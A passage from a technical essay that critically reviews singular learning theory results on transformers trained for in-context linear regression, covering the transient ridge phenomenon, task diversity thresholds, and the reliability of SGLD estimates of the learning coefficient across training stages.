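The predicted sign of the slope is also unclear. In the rule as printed, the waiting time grows with the free energy of the first solution minus that of the second, so the slope should be positive if the effective inverse temperature is positive. But Lakkapragada counts the negative slope in modular addition as support for the rule.

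Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the learning coefficient. With 1,000 samples, as in Chen and colleagues' runs, a step between two 4-gon variants changes the loss term of the free energy by 49 and the complexity term, λ log n, by an estimated 0.5 to 13. The plot would therefore mostly relate waiting times to drops in loss. The detection threshold also makes small drops easier to miss. In Chen and colleagues' network, the drop in loss from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is only about 3 percent of the drop from the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 5⁺-gon, so this method would miss it.

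A better test would compare steps with the same drop in loss but different changes in the coefficient. Each of the six steps between 4-gon variants lowers the loss by 0.0486, while the estimated rise in the coefficient ranges from 0.07 to 1.90. Measuring the waiting times for these steps over many runs from comparable starting points would show whether the coefficient helps predict them.

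## Ridge regression and memorized tasks in transformers trained on in-context regression

In the toy autoencoder, the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon appeared in the sampled posterior but never during gradient training. Some transformers trained on in-context regression do switch during training, from predicting roughly as ridge regression does to predicting from a memorized list of tasks. Both methods have exact formulas, so researchers can compare a network's predictions with them at any step of training.

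### The task

A network learns in context when it works out a rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Here the input is a sequence of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. Each x is a vector of D numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each y is a single number given by

y = t·x + noise.

The vector t is the task. It stays the same throughout a sequence and is not part of the network's input. The network predicts each y from the x paired with it and the earlier (x, y) pairs. The loss is the squared error averaged over all predictions in the sequence.

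Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number of tasks by drawing a list of M tasks from a standard normal distribution before training. M is the task diversity. Each training sequence used one task from this list, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise, so the network saw the same M tasks repeatedly but never the same sequence twice.

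### The two predictors

Both predictors estimate the task from the earlier pairs and then multiply the estimate by the current x. The memorized-task predictor, which the papers call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), takes a weighted average of the tasks on the list:

t̂ = p₁t₁ + … + p_M t_M, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum runs over the earlier pairs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits the earlier pairs well gets a large weight. Before the first pair, all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the average of the tasks in the list.

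The ridge predictor doesn't use the list. It chooses the t that minimizes

Σⱼ (yⱼ − t·xⱼ)² + σ²|t|²,

which has the solution t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. The rows of X are the earlier inputs, y holds their labels and I is the identity matrix. The second term pulls the estimate toward zero, and before the first pair the estimate is exactly zero.

To see how far the two can differ, take D = 1, a list with only the tasks +1 and −1, and σ² = 0.125. Suppose the context holds the single pair (1, 0.5). Task +1 misses the label by 0.5 and gets a weight proportional to exp(−0.25/0.25) = e⁻¹. Task −1 misses by 1.5 and gets exp(−2.25/0.25) = e⁻⁹. The memorized-task estimate is

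(e⁻¹ − e⁻⁹) / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999,

and the ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 0.125) ≈ 0.444. If the true task is +1, the memorized-task estimate is almost perfect and ridge is off by more than half. If the true task is 0.5, more pairs bring ridge closer to 0.5, but the memorized-task estimate stays near 1 however many pairs it gets.

We can average the squared error of each estimate over the noise and the possible tasks, keeping one context pair with x = 1:

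| Predictor | Tasks +1 and −1 | New tasks from a standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized tasks | 0.007 | 0.41 |
| Ridge | 0.111 | 0.111 |

### Why memorized tasks are optimal for every finite M

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average value of y given the context. When the tasks come from a finite list, Bayes' rule gives each task the weight pₘ, so the memorized-task predictor computes this average and has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. When every sequence has a new task from the normal distribution, the average is an integral over all possible tasks instead of a sum over the list, which gives ridge regression with penalty σ².

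As M grows, the list of training tasks covers the space of tasks more densely, so for a fixed context the memorized-task estimate approaches the ridge estimate and the gap in training loss shrinks. At any finite M, however, a network at the ridge solution can still lower its training loss by specializing to the tasks on the list.

The gap comes mostly from the early predictions. With D = 8 and σ² = 0.125, two tasks from the list typically give labels that differ by about 4 for the same input, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. A single pair therefore rules out most of the wrong tasks, and by a rough calculation three or four pairs are usually enough to identify the right one among 128. Ridge regression does not use the list, so after three pairs five of the eight directions of t are still unknown, and the expected squared error on the next label is about 5. Once the context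 holds well over eight pairs, both estimates are close to the true task.

Both predictors apply Bayesian inference to the hidden task, separately for each sequence. The free energy formula describes a different posterior, over the network's weights, so a network can be at a solution that this posterior disfavors and still compute a perfectly Bayesian prediction.

### The task diversity threshold

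Raventós and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on tasks with D = 8, 16 pairs per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 64 tasks, its loss closely followed that of the memorized-task predictor. As the number of tasks grew further, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorized-task predictor did. It then predicted well on new tasks, but its training loss was above the minimum.

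Too little training could have caused this, so Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of data while keeping M fixed, raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024 sequences and, in a separate test, doubling the number of steps. More data per task should bring a network closer to the memorized-task predictor. It did so for smaller M, but above what they call the task diversity threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge.

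They also tested tasks lying between two tasks from the training list. At M = 32, the network matched the memorized-task predictor along the whole path and did badly in the middle. At M = 32,768, it did as well as ridge in the middle, where the memorized-task predictor still failed. A predictor that replaced each task in the list with a small Gaussian cloud of the best width also did worse than the network on new tasks, so the network was doing more than recalling the tasks imprecisely.

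The threshold depends on the network as well as the task. A smaller transformer with 4 layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold, while weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered it. In the 8-dimensional problem with fixed noise, a network's ability to represent the memorized-task solution seems to matter.

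Memorization also depends on the shape of the task distribution. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) varied this shape while keeping the number of tasks, M, at 256. Transformers started memorizing later when the task list's fourth-order statistics were closer to those of a Gaussian, and they stayed near ridge regression throughout the run when those statistics matched.

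Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the networks lie in the same part of weight space. They measured the training loss along the straight line between the weights of a network trained on M tasks and those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. For large M the two networks were in the same basin, but below 8,192 tasks large loss barriers separated them. This supports treating the ridge and memorizing solutions as separate regions, though a barrier on the straight line doesn't rule out a curved path without one.

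### Networks that approach ridge and then leave it

In a longer study of the smaller transformer, Raventós and colleagues measured the network's distance from ridge at each training step. When the number of tasks, M, was below the threshold, the distance first fell and then rose as the network approached the memorized-task predictor. Up to about 1,000 tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge grew roughly as M to the power 0.47, so doubling the number of tasks delayed it by about 40 percent. Above the threshold, the distance kept falling, even when they extended training from 500,000 to 2 million steps.

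Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, studied the same effect and named it forgetting. When they trained networks on 128 to 2,048 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell until it matched that of ridge, then rose again, ending between the losses of the two predictors. Networks trained on 16 to 64 tasks generalized only partly and didn't forget, while those trained on 4,096 or more matched ridge and stayed there. Panwar and colleagues suggested that a bias toward simple solutions might explain the pattern, but they didn't measure simplicity.

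Carroll and colleagues call it the transient ridge phenomenon. To track it, they trained 24 transformers, with M from 1 to 32,768 and one with unlimited tasks. Each transformer had 2 layers and 2.65 million parameters. The tasks were 8-dimensional, with 16 pairs per sequence and a noise variance of 0.125. Each network trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 new sequences, about 154 million sequences in total.

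All 24 networks started from the same initial weights. The task lists were nested, so each list contained every task on the shorter ones. The first task, called the root task, was on every list, so all the networks could be compared on sequences that use it. Using the same initial weights removes differences due to the starting point, but it also means that the main results don't show how much the outcome varies between starting points.

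The networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorized-task predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge. The two trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between the predictors. Their loss was still falling slowly when training stopped, so longer training might have moved them.

This threshold is far lower than the one for the 8-layer network, but the two thresholds don't measure quite the same thing. Raventós and colleagues looked at the direction in which extra data moves a network, while Carroll and colleagues looked at where the network ends up. The networks also differ in depth and width, and the noise variances differ by a factor of two.

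With M from 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell toward ridge's loss and then rose to the memorized-task predictor's loss. With 6 or 8 tasks it fell only part of the way, and with 182 or 256 it rose only part of the way. The table gives the step at which this loss was lowest and the number of sequences per task the network had seen by then.

| Tasks M | Step of lowest loss on new tasks | Sequences per task by that step |
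|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 164,000 |
| 32 | 3,180 | 102,000 |
| 46 | 3,300 | 73,000 |
| 64 | 9,200 | 147,000 |
| 128 | 14,700 | 118,000 |
| 256 | 29,700 | 119,000 |

The minimum comes later with more tasks, but the time to reach it hardly changes between 32 and 46 tasks, then almost triples by 64. A single power law like the one for Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformer would fit these numbers badly. The number of sequences per task varies by only a factor of about two while M grows sixteenfold.

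These step counts also depend on the learning rate, which scales the size of each step and rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps. It was almost six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so the delay between M = 16 and M = 128 is larger when measured by total learning than by step count.

### Comparing the trajectories by principal components

The loss on new tasks shows that a network's performance changes, but different predictors can have the same loss, so Carroll and colleagues compared the predictions themselves. They recorded a network's 16 predictions on each of 512 fixed sequences that use the root task, which gives 8,192 numbers. These numbers represent the network's behavior at one moment as a point in an 8,192-dimensional space, and the point moves along a path during training.

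They recorded 2,203 such points for each of the 24 networks and applied principal component analysis to all the points together. The analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Because the networks share these directions, their paths can be drawn in one plot. The researchers added the two ideal predictors afterwards, so these did not affect the directions.

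The first component roughly follows the progress of training and the loss on the root task. The second roughly separates the memorized-task predictors from ridge. In the plane of these two components, networks trained on few tasks go straight to their memorized-task predictor. As the number of tasks M increases, the paths bend further toward ridge before turning toward the memorized-task predictor. When M is above the threshold, the paths go straight to ridge and stay there.

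A bend of this kind can appear without any change of solution. When principal component analysis is applied to a random walk in many dimensions, the components over time look like cosine waves. If the first is cos(πs) and the second cos(2πs), where s runs from 0 to 1 over the walk, then

second component = 2 · (first component)² − 1.

Plotted against each other, they form a parabola, which is an example of a Lissajous curve. The parabola has a turning point halfway, although nothing special happens there. Carroll and colleagues warn that the turning points in their plot need independent support. They treat these points as meaningful because the points coincide with the minima of the loss on new tasks, which doesn't depend on the component analysis.

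The contributions of individual predictions to the second component provide further support. The third, fourth and fifth predictions in a sequence contribute most. They follow two to four pairs, when knowing the list helps most and the two predictors differ strongly. The researchers also measured each network's distance from both predictors without reducing the number of dimensions.

The two-dimensional picture still accounts for only 27.5 percent of the variation. Recording points at equal intervals throughout training gives noticeably different curves from recording them more densely at the start. The number of sequences matters less, since 16 give a similar picture to 512.

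Three smaller versions of the network, with fewer attention heads or narrower layers, behaved similarly, though the threshold rose slightly with network size. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same pair of predictors, one memorizing and one generalizing, in transformers trained on classification and on draws from urns.

### Why some networks stay at ridge

The networks above the threshold, which stay at ridge, are harder to explain than those that leave it, because the memorized-task predictor has the lower loss at every finite M. The free energy formula alone doesn't account for them, since the more accurate solution always has the lower free energy once n is large enough. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons and leave the question open.

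These networks may have needed more training, though two results count against this. At M = 362, the network had seen about 424,000 sequences per task by the end, more than three times as many as the network with 128 tasks had seen when it began to move away from ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also extended training fourfold, and the threshold didn't move. Both runs could still have been too short if the training needed before a network begins to move away from ridge grows much faster than M near the threshold.

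Limited capacity is the other obvious possibility. A list of 362 tasks contains only 2,896 numbers, which is little for a network with 2.65 million parameters. But the network also has to compare every task with the context and turn the errors into weights within two layers. If its best approximation to this calculation has a higher loss than its version of ridge, switching would raise the loss. The slightly lower thresholds of the smaller networks fit this explanation, but Carroll and colleagues don't establish where the limit lies.

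The same uncertainty affects any comparison of the two solutions in weight space. The weights of a 5-gon or a 6-gon in the toy autoencoder are known to several decimal places, but the formulas for the transformer describe only what a network should predict, and many different weights might produce nearly the same predictions. Carroll and colleagues checked the agreement mainly on inputs like those in training, so a network that predicts nearly as ridge regression does on these sequences may behave differently on others. They could estimate the loss of both ideal predictors from the formulas, but the learning coefficient is defined at a particular set of weights, so they could estimate it only for the networks that training produced.

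## Measured coefficients of the ridge and memorized-task solutions

Carroll and colleagues explain the paths of their transformers as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. The memorized-task solution has the lower training loss, but its learning coefficient should rise with the number of tasks M, because the network must store more tasks. To check this, they estimated the coefficients of the trained networks.

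### Three regimes of task diversity

At low M, the memorized-task solution should have the lower loss and the lower coefficient. With a single task, for example, the network can ignore the context and multiply each x by eight fixed numbers, while ridge has to infer the task from each sequence. The free energy formula then never favors ridge, so training should go straight to the memorized-task solution.

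At intermediate M, the memorized-task solution should still have a lower loss than ridge but a higher coefficient. The formula then favors ridge at small n and the memorized-task solution at large n. If more training acts like more samples, a network should first approach ridge and then move away from it, and it should move away later when M is larger.

Carroll and colleagues expect that, at high M, the memorized-task solution has only a slightly lower loss than the ridge solution but a much higher learning coefficient. The formula would then favor the memorized-task solution only at very large n, so a network should reach the ridge solution and still be there when training ends.

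These regimes match the paths the networks took, but the researchers had already seen those paths when they proposed the explanation. A real test would check whether the losses and coefficients change with M as the explanation requires. It also assumes that the lower-order terms of the two free energies cancel, including the prior's contribution. Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their training procedure gives no reason to choose any particular prior.

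### Estimates for fully trained networks

At the end of training, the networks trained on few tasks represented the memorized-task solution, and the network trained on unlimited tasks represented ridge.

Carroll and colleagues ran eight SGLD chains from each network, each for 4,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, with a step size of 0.00005 and weak localization (γ = 0.01). They discarded the first 2,500 steps and averaged the loss over the remaining 1,500. They looked for a range of settings in which the step size did not affect the estimate, then used the largest nβ they could within that range, which was 30, for every network.

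As expected, the gap in loss between the two ideal predictors shrank as M grew, and the trained networks came close to the loss of the memorized-task predictor below the task diversity threshold and to that of ridge above it.

The measured coefficients partly fit the explanation. For networks that had memorized their tasks, the estimate rose with the number of tasks, M. As the explanation requires, it crossed the ridge value around the M at which networks begin to approach ridge and then leave it. For large M the estimates converged to the ridge value, as expected, since those networks had ended at ridge. Three smaller versions of the network gave qualitatively similar results.

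Above M = 32, however, the estimate for memorized tasks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest the trained networks may only partly implement the memorized-task predictor.

Another weakness of the comparison with ridge is that Carroll and colleagues compare every M with a single value, taken from the network trained on unlimited tasks. The learning coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights, so a comparison at M = 64 needs the coefficient of the ridge weights under the loss for those 64 tasks. At intermediate M, the ridge weights may not be a local minimum of the training loss, since networks move away from them, and the volume definition of the coefficient would then not apply.

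### What nβ = 30 can measure

The usual choice for nβ is n / log n. For the 153.6 million sequences in each training run, this would be about 8.1 million, whereas an nβ of 30 corresponds to only about 150 sequences. The choice makes no difference if the loss is exactly quadratic, but a transformer's loss is at best quadratic only near a minimum, and a small nβ lets the chains move far from it.

The estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 60 means the sampled networks' loss is on average 2 higher than the trained network's. The loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions in a sequence. A network that always predicts zero has a loss of about 8.1, and the noise alone contributes 0.125. Any estimate above 240 would therefore mean that the sampled networks predict worse, on average, than a network that always predicts zero. If the true coefficients are in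 the hundreds or thousands, these settings can't measure them properly.

### Convergence of the sampling chains

Carroll and colleagues checked the chains with the Geweke diagnostic, which takes the difference between the average of the first 10 percent of the recorded steps and the average of the last 50 percent, then divides it by its estimated random error. A result between −2 and 2 suggests that the chain has settled. Most of their chains gave results well outside this range.

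The researchers reply that the test is too sensitive when the samples cluster tightly, because even a tiny trend is then large compared with the random error. They instead divided the same difference by the overall average. By this measure, the drift was below 1 percent for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 percent for 22. The traces also looked stable by eye, except at the final checkpoints of networks trained on few tasks, which they describe as still underconverged.

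The reply is reasonable about the trend itself, but the error can be large even when the trend is small. We can calculate the error for a quadratic bowl. A chain with these settings would record 99 percent of the full contribution for a direction with curvature 1, 38 percent for one with curvature 0.1, and 5 percent for one with curvature 0.01. A hundred directions with curvature 0.01 should add 50 to the estimate, but would add only about 2.4. They would raise the loss by about 0.025 during the recorded steps, which is 0.6 percent of an average loss of 4.

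The exceptions also cast doubt on the main result. A chain that has not settled usually gives too low an estimate, and the estimates below the ridge value come from the networks trained on few tasks. If the sampler underestimates the coefficients of these networks more than it underestimates ridge's, the true crossing should be at a lower M than the measured one, or there may be no crossing at all.

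### The flattening above 32 tasks

Slow sampling could also produce the unexpected plateau. As M grows, each task appears in a smaller share of the training sequences, so the loss becomes less sensitive to errors in any one task.

A simplified network that stores each task as eight separate weights illustrates the size of the effect. Changing one weight by δ adds about δ² to the squared error, but only in the one sequence out of M that uses the task, so the curvature in that direction is 2/M. The 8M such directions together should contribute 4M to the learning coefficient. The table compares this with what chains run with the published settings would record.

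| Tasks M | Exact contribution of the stored tasks | Contribution recorded by the chains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 22 |
| 16 | 64 | 29 |
| 32 | 128 | 34 |
| 64 | 256 | 36 |
| 128 | 512 | 38 |

The exact contribution quadruples between M = 32 and M = 128, but the recorded one barely rises. The simplified curve flattens at about the same M as the measured one, but this is partly luck, because a real transformer does not store its tasks this neatly and rescaling its weights would change the curvatures. The calculation also implies that the recorded loss drifts by several percent, which is more than it did for most of the tested checkpoints. But the checkpoints with noticeable drift came from fully trained networks with few tasks, which are the networks that memorize.

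Longer chains alone would help only to a limited extent, because at nβ = 30 an estimate of 512 would require the loss to rise by 17 on average, about twice the loss of a network that always predicts zero. Repeating the measurement at M = 64 and M = 128 with a larger nβ and much longer chains would show whether the plateau comes from the networks or from the sampler. If it comes from the sampler, the true coefficients at these M are higher than the estimates, which would strengthen the case that memorizing is the more complex solution.

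### How much loss a coefficient gap can offset

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of the toy autoencoder, but nobody has done this for the regression transformers. Carroll and colleagues also did not calculate a critical sample size. At high M, they had no network at the memorized-task solution whose coefficient they could estimate. We can still ask how large the coefficient gap would have to be.

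For n = 153.6 million training sequences, the natural logarithm of n is 18.85, so a coefficient gap of 100 corresponds to a free energy difference of 1,885. Dividing by n gives an equivalent loss gap of about 0.000012 per sequence, in units of log-likelihood. If the memorized-task solution's loss is lower by more than that, the posterior gives it more weight.

The conversion to squared error depends on the noise variance in the likelihood. With the true variance of 0.125, the negative log-likelihood of a sequence is 64 times the average squared error, up to a constant, so the gap of 0.000012 corresponds to a critical difference of only 0.0000002 in average squared error. The estimator uses the average squared error itself as the loss, which makes the critical difference 0.000012. The calculations below use the estimator's scaling because it is more favorable to ridge.

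The actual loss gap between the ideal predictors is much larger, even above the threshold. After five, six and seven pairs, ridge has no information about three, two and one of the task's eight directions, respectively. Each unknown direction adds 1 to its expected squared error, for a total of 6 over the three predictions. With 362 tasks, the memorized-task predictor has usually identified the task by then, and its errors over the same three predictions add up to less than 1. It does at least as well as ridge on the other 13 predictions because it is optimal for the training distribution. Averaged over all 16 predictions, the loss gap with 362 tasks is therefore at least 0.3.

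No coefficient gap could offset this at the end of training. The gap would have to be about 2.4 million, but the learning coefficient at a minimum cannot exceed half the number of weights, about 1.3 million for this network.

Counting the numbers that the network has to store gives a more realistic estimate of the coefficient gap. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) does this kind of calculation for a simpler problem, a Bayesian learner modeling documents generated from a fixed set of topics. The excess loss of the specialized solution is, to leading order, half the number of topic parameters divided by the number of training tokens. Above a certain number of topics, a general in-context solution appears first and the specialized one later replaces it. The interval between these two transitions widens as the number of topics grows.

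The same count gives a coefficient of 4 per task for regression. The critical sample sizes below use this as the coefficient gap and 0.3 as the loss gap.

| Tasks M | Assumed coefficient gap | Critical sample size | In batches of 1,024 | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 17,000 | 16 | predicted new tasks best at step 14,700, then memorized |
| 362 | 1,448 | 52,000 | 51 | stayed at ridge for all 150,000 steps |

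The loss gap of 0.3 is a lower bound, so with these coefficient gaps the posterior would switch even earlier. The true coefficient gaps are uncertain because both solutions also need weights for the calculation. But to delay the switch at M = 128 until step 14,700, the coefficient gap would have to be about 270,000, more than a thousand times the largest estimate that makes sense at nβ = 30.

The number of training sequences therefore can't play the role of n in the free energy formula for these networks. The formula predicts the order of the two solutions at intermediate M, but the switch happens about 900 times later than it predicts with that n. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance between training and Bayesian learning, so the late switch doesn't directly contradict them, but it does undermine their explanation of the third regime. At M = 362, the difference between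 the ideal predictors is too large for complexity to keep a Bayesian learner at ridge. Either the transformer can't represent the memorized-task predictor well enough to gain from it, or gradient training doesn't find it.

### Why networks stay at ridge

Carroll and colleagues list four possible reasons why the switch stops happening above the threshold: limited capacity, too little training, loss of plasticity and non-Bayesian training.

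#### Limited capacity

A capacity limit would have to take effect at around 256 tasks in Carroll and colleagues' main network, and the posterior would then also favor ridge. The smaller networks have slightly lower thresholds, which is weak evidence for such a limit.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives stronger evidence for a capacity limit in a related problem. It studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains, which are random processes where each state depends only on the one before. A network can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence so far, which works for new chains and corresponds to the ridge solution. Alternatively, it can identify the chain and recall its probabilities, which corresponds to the memorized-task solution.

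Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. Below the first, the networks memorize without passing through the best general solution. Between the two, they generalize for a while and then memorize. Above the second, they appear to keep generalizing indefinitely. The researchers attribute the first threshold to a race between the parts of the network that generalize and the parts that memorize, and the second to a limit on what the network can represent. When they examined individual chains, they found signs that a network above the second threshold can't reliably store and recall any of them.

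Turnbull and Simon's experiment complicates this account, because whether their transformers memorized depended on the shape of the task distribution. The number of values to store was always the same, so a simple storage limit can't explain the difference. A limit on the calculation that compares tasks with the context might explain it, but only if that limit depended on how the tasks were arranged.

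#### Too little training

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the duration of the general phase grows as the number of chains approaches the second threshold, roughly as one over the square of the remaining distance. Near such a threshold, training four times as long lets a network memorize only about half of the remaining range. If regression behaves the same way, Raventós and colleagues could have missed a small shift in the threshold when they trained four times as long, because the numbers of tasks they tested were far apart.

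*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also finds that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Once there are enough tasks for the two predictors to give similar outputs, this time can approach infinity. In Carroll and colleagues' setting, however, the predictors still differ substantially at 362 tasks.

The timing within their runs is also evidence against the explanation that these networks trained for too little time. The networks trained on 362, 512 and 724 tasks reached their lowest loss on new tasks at steps 28,300, 34,400 and 39,900, respectively. Each then trained for at least another 110,000 steps and still ended near ridge. If they were going to memorize their training tasks, the process had become very slow.

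#### Lost plasticity

Additional training may also have less effect later on, because Carroll and colleagues suggest that a network may be able to change its solution only for a limited period. In their runs, the estimated coefficients of all the networks fall late in training. The step at which loss on new tasks is lowest comes later as M grows, and it begins to overlap with this fall roughly at the threshold.

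The proposed mechanism comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), an earlier study of a smaller regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. During a similar fall, many weights in several parts of that network shrank to nearly zero, which could make a new solution harder to learn. This would explain why longer training did not move Raventós and colleagues' threshold.

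So far the only evidence is a coincidence in timing. Carroll and colleagues did not show that the same weights collapse in their networks near the threshold, or that preventing the collapse lets a network with 362 tasks memorize. The collapse might instead result from settling at ridge. Turnbull and Simon's result would also need further explanation, since the arrangement of the tasks would have to affect whether a network leaves ridge before the period ends.

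#### Training that is not Bayesian

Finally, gradient training may not follow the posterior over weights closely enough for the free energy formula to apply. Raventós and colleagues describe networks above the threshold as non-Bayesian in-context learners, because the networks' predictions are not optimal for the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues point out that the training process itself may depart from Bayesian learning.

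The sums above support this if the network can represent the memorized-task predictor at M = 362. They also support it at M = 128. The network has enough capacity there, since it eventually memorizes the tasks, but it moves away from the ridge solution far later than a posterior based on the number of training sequences would.

The departure may depend partly on the learning rate. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that, in an experiment on draws from urns, gradually lowering the learning rate kept transformers closer to the Bayesian path from generalizing to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues never lowered theirs, and repeating their runs with a falling rate would show whether the threshold moves. A more direct test of capacity would be to train a network on 362 tasks starting from weights that already implement the memorized-task predictor, if such weights can be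 constructed. If the network kept a lower loss than ridge, limited capacity could not explain why ordinary training stays at ridge, and the memorized-task solution's learning coefficient could be estimated.

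## How the coefficient changes while in-context regression is learned

Carroll and colleagues compared the ridge and memorized-task solutions using networks at the end of training, long after some had begun to move away from the ridge solution. To follow complexity during training, researchers save a network's weights at many steps and estimate the coefficient at each of these checkpoints.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for a transformer trained with unlimited task diversity, which had no list of tasks to memorize. This is the 50,000-weight network whose shrinking weights suggested that a network may lose its ability to change. An earlier version of the paper used the word "drives" in its title, but the published version claims only suggestive evidence that complexity and development are linked.

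The two-layer network was trained for 500,000 steps on four-dimensional tasks, with eight pairs per sequence and a noise variance of 0.125.

### Dividing training at the plateaus

The coefficient of the favored solution stays constant between two posterior transitions. By analogy, Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau in the estimated coefficient as the boundary between two stages of training. They smooth the curve of estimates and compute its slope against the logarithm of the step number. They place a boundary where the slope is zero, or comes closest to zero without reaching it.

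The number of boundaries depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how small a slope counts as flat. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgment, and it gave five stages in each of five runs with different initial weights and batches.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
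| 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.6 |

The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also easy to see in the loss. The estimates mainly add the later ones.

### What the network learns in each stage

In the first stage, the network learns the best prediction that ignores the context. This prediction is zero, because a task is equally likely to point in any direction. The average squared prediction fell to 0.1 shortly after the stage ended, while the average squared label is about 4.1. When tasks come from a finite list, the best context-free prediction uses the average task. Hoogland and colleagues also trained networks on finite lists, and their predictions came closer to the average-task prediction than to zero.

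In the second stage, the network began to use the context. A network that learns from examples should improve along a sequence, so the researchers compared the loss on later predictions with the loss on earlier ones. The improvement appeared during this stage. At first, the network got better at using the first few pairs but worse at using the later ones. From about step 23,000, the gain between the fourth and eighth predictions stayed roughly constant, while the gain between the first and fourth kept growing until the end of training.

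In the third and fourth stages, the loss on ordinary sequences still fell slightly, but the network got worse on unusually large inputs. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, its performance declined on inputs with more than about three times the normal variance. In the original measurements, performance declined only on large inputs and kept improving on large tasks, although Carroll and colleagues summarize these stages as a loss of performance on tasks of large magnitude.

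Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the coefficient during the fifth stage. The estimate rose by 3.6, less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 across estimates repeated with different random seeds.

### How much of the rise comes from the loss

The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss at the sampled weights, then multiplies the difference by nβ, which Hoogland and colleagues set to 66.7. If the average sampled loss stayed constant, a fall of 0.32 in the checkpoint's loss would raise the estimate by 21.3, and a fall of 2.21 would raise it by 147. These increases almost exactly match the estimate's actual rises in the first two stages.

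| Stage | Measured change in the estimate | Change from the checkpoint's loss alone | Implied change in average sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21.4 | +21.3 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +149 | +147 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −12.3 | +4.7 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −44.1 | +3.3 | −0.71 |
| 5 | +3.6 | +1.9 | +0.02 |

So the sampled networks were about as inaccurate after the original network learned to use the context as they were before. The sampling noise probably destroys the new ability, which would fit a higher coefficient because it would mean the ability needs precise weights. But a sampler that always settled at the same loss would produce the same rise whatever the true coefficients were, so the rise of 149 adds little information beyond the loss curve.

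The formula doesn't guarantee this agreement. Hoogland and colleagues also studied a small language model, using nβ = 21.7. Its loss fell by 2.33 in the first stage. That drop alone would raise the estimate by 51, but the estimate rose by only 26.

The coefficient falls in stages 3 and 4 even though the checkpoint's own loss hardly changes. It falls because the sampled networks become much more accurate, which means the network has become more robust to noise in its weights.

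### Checkpoints that are not minima

The learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not minima. The first plateau is probably close to a saddle, since the loss falls by another 2.21 after it. Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that the estimator works at all far from a minimum, because the sampling chains could follow directions in which the loss falls.

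They give three reasons for using it anyway. Lau and colleagues recovered known coefficients from trained weights that may not have been exact minima. Chen and colleagues obtained sensible curves during the training of the toy autoencoder. Their own estimates were also stable when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough.

These reasons don't establish what the estimate means in the middle of a stage. The first test used trained weights that were close to minima. The toy autoencoder's curves included negative estimates, and chains that escaped to lower losses may have exaggerated its staircase. Stability is also weak evidence, because a strong pull makes any estimate more stable.

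Cai's formula for a slope shows how large the error could be with Hoogland and colleagues' settings. With nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, a gradient of length 0.1 contributes about −3 to the estimate, which is small compared with the rise in stage 2. A gradient of length 0.5 contributes about −84. Measuring the gradient of the population loss at each checkpoint would show which estimates this affects.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may give the coefficient of a different loss surface, on which the current weights are at a critical point. They leave constructing such a surface to future work. Without one, an estimate from the middle of a stage isn't the coefficient of any known solution. It can still be read as a measure of robustness, meaning how much the loss rises when noise of a fixed strength disturbs the weights.

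Chains that drift to lower loss are unlikely to explain the falls in the coefficient in stages 3 and 4. If a chain started at the beginning of stage 4 drifted down to the loss at the end of the stage, its estimate would be only 3.3 too low. This error would also make the measured fall smaller than the true one.

### Weight collapse

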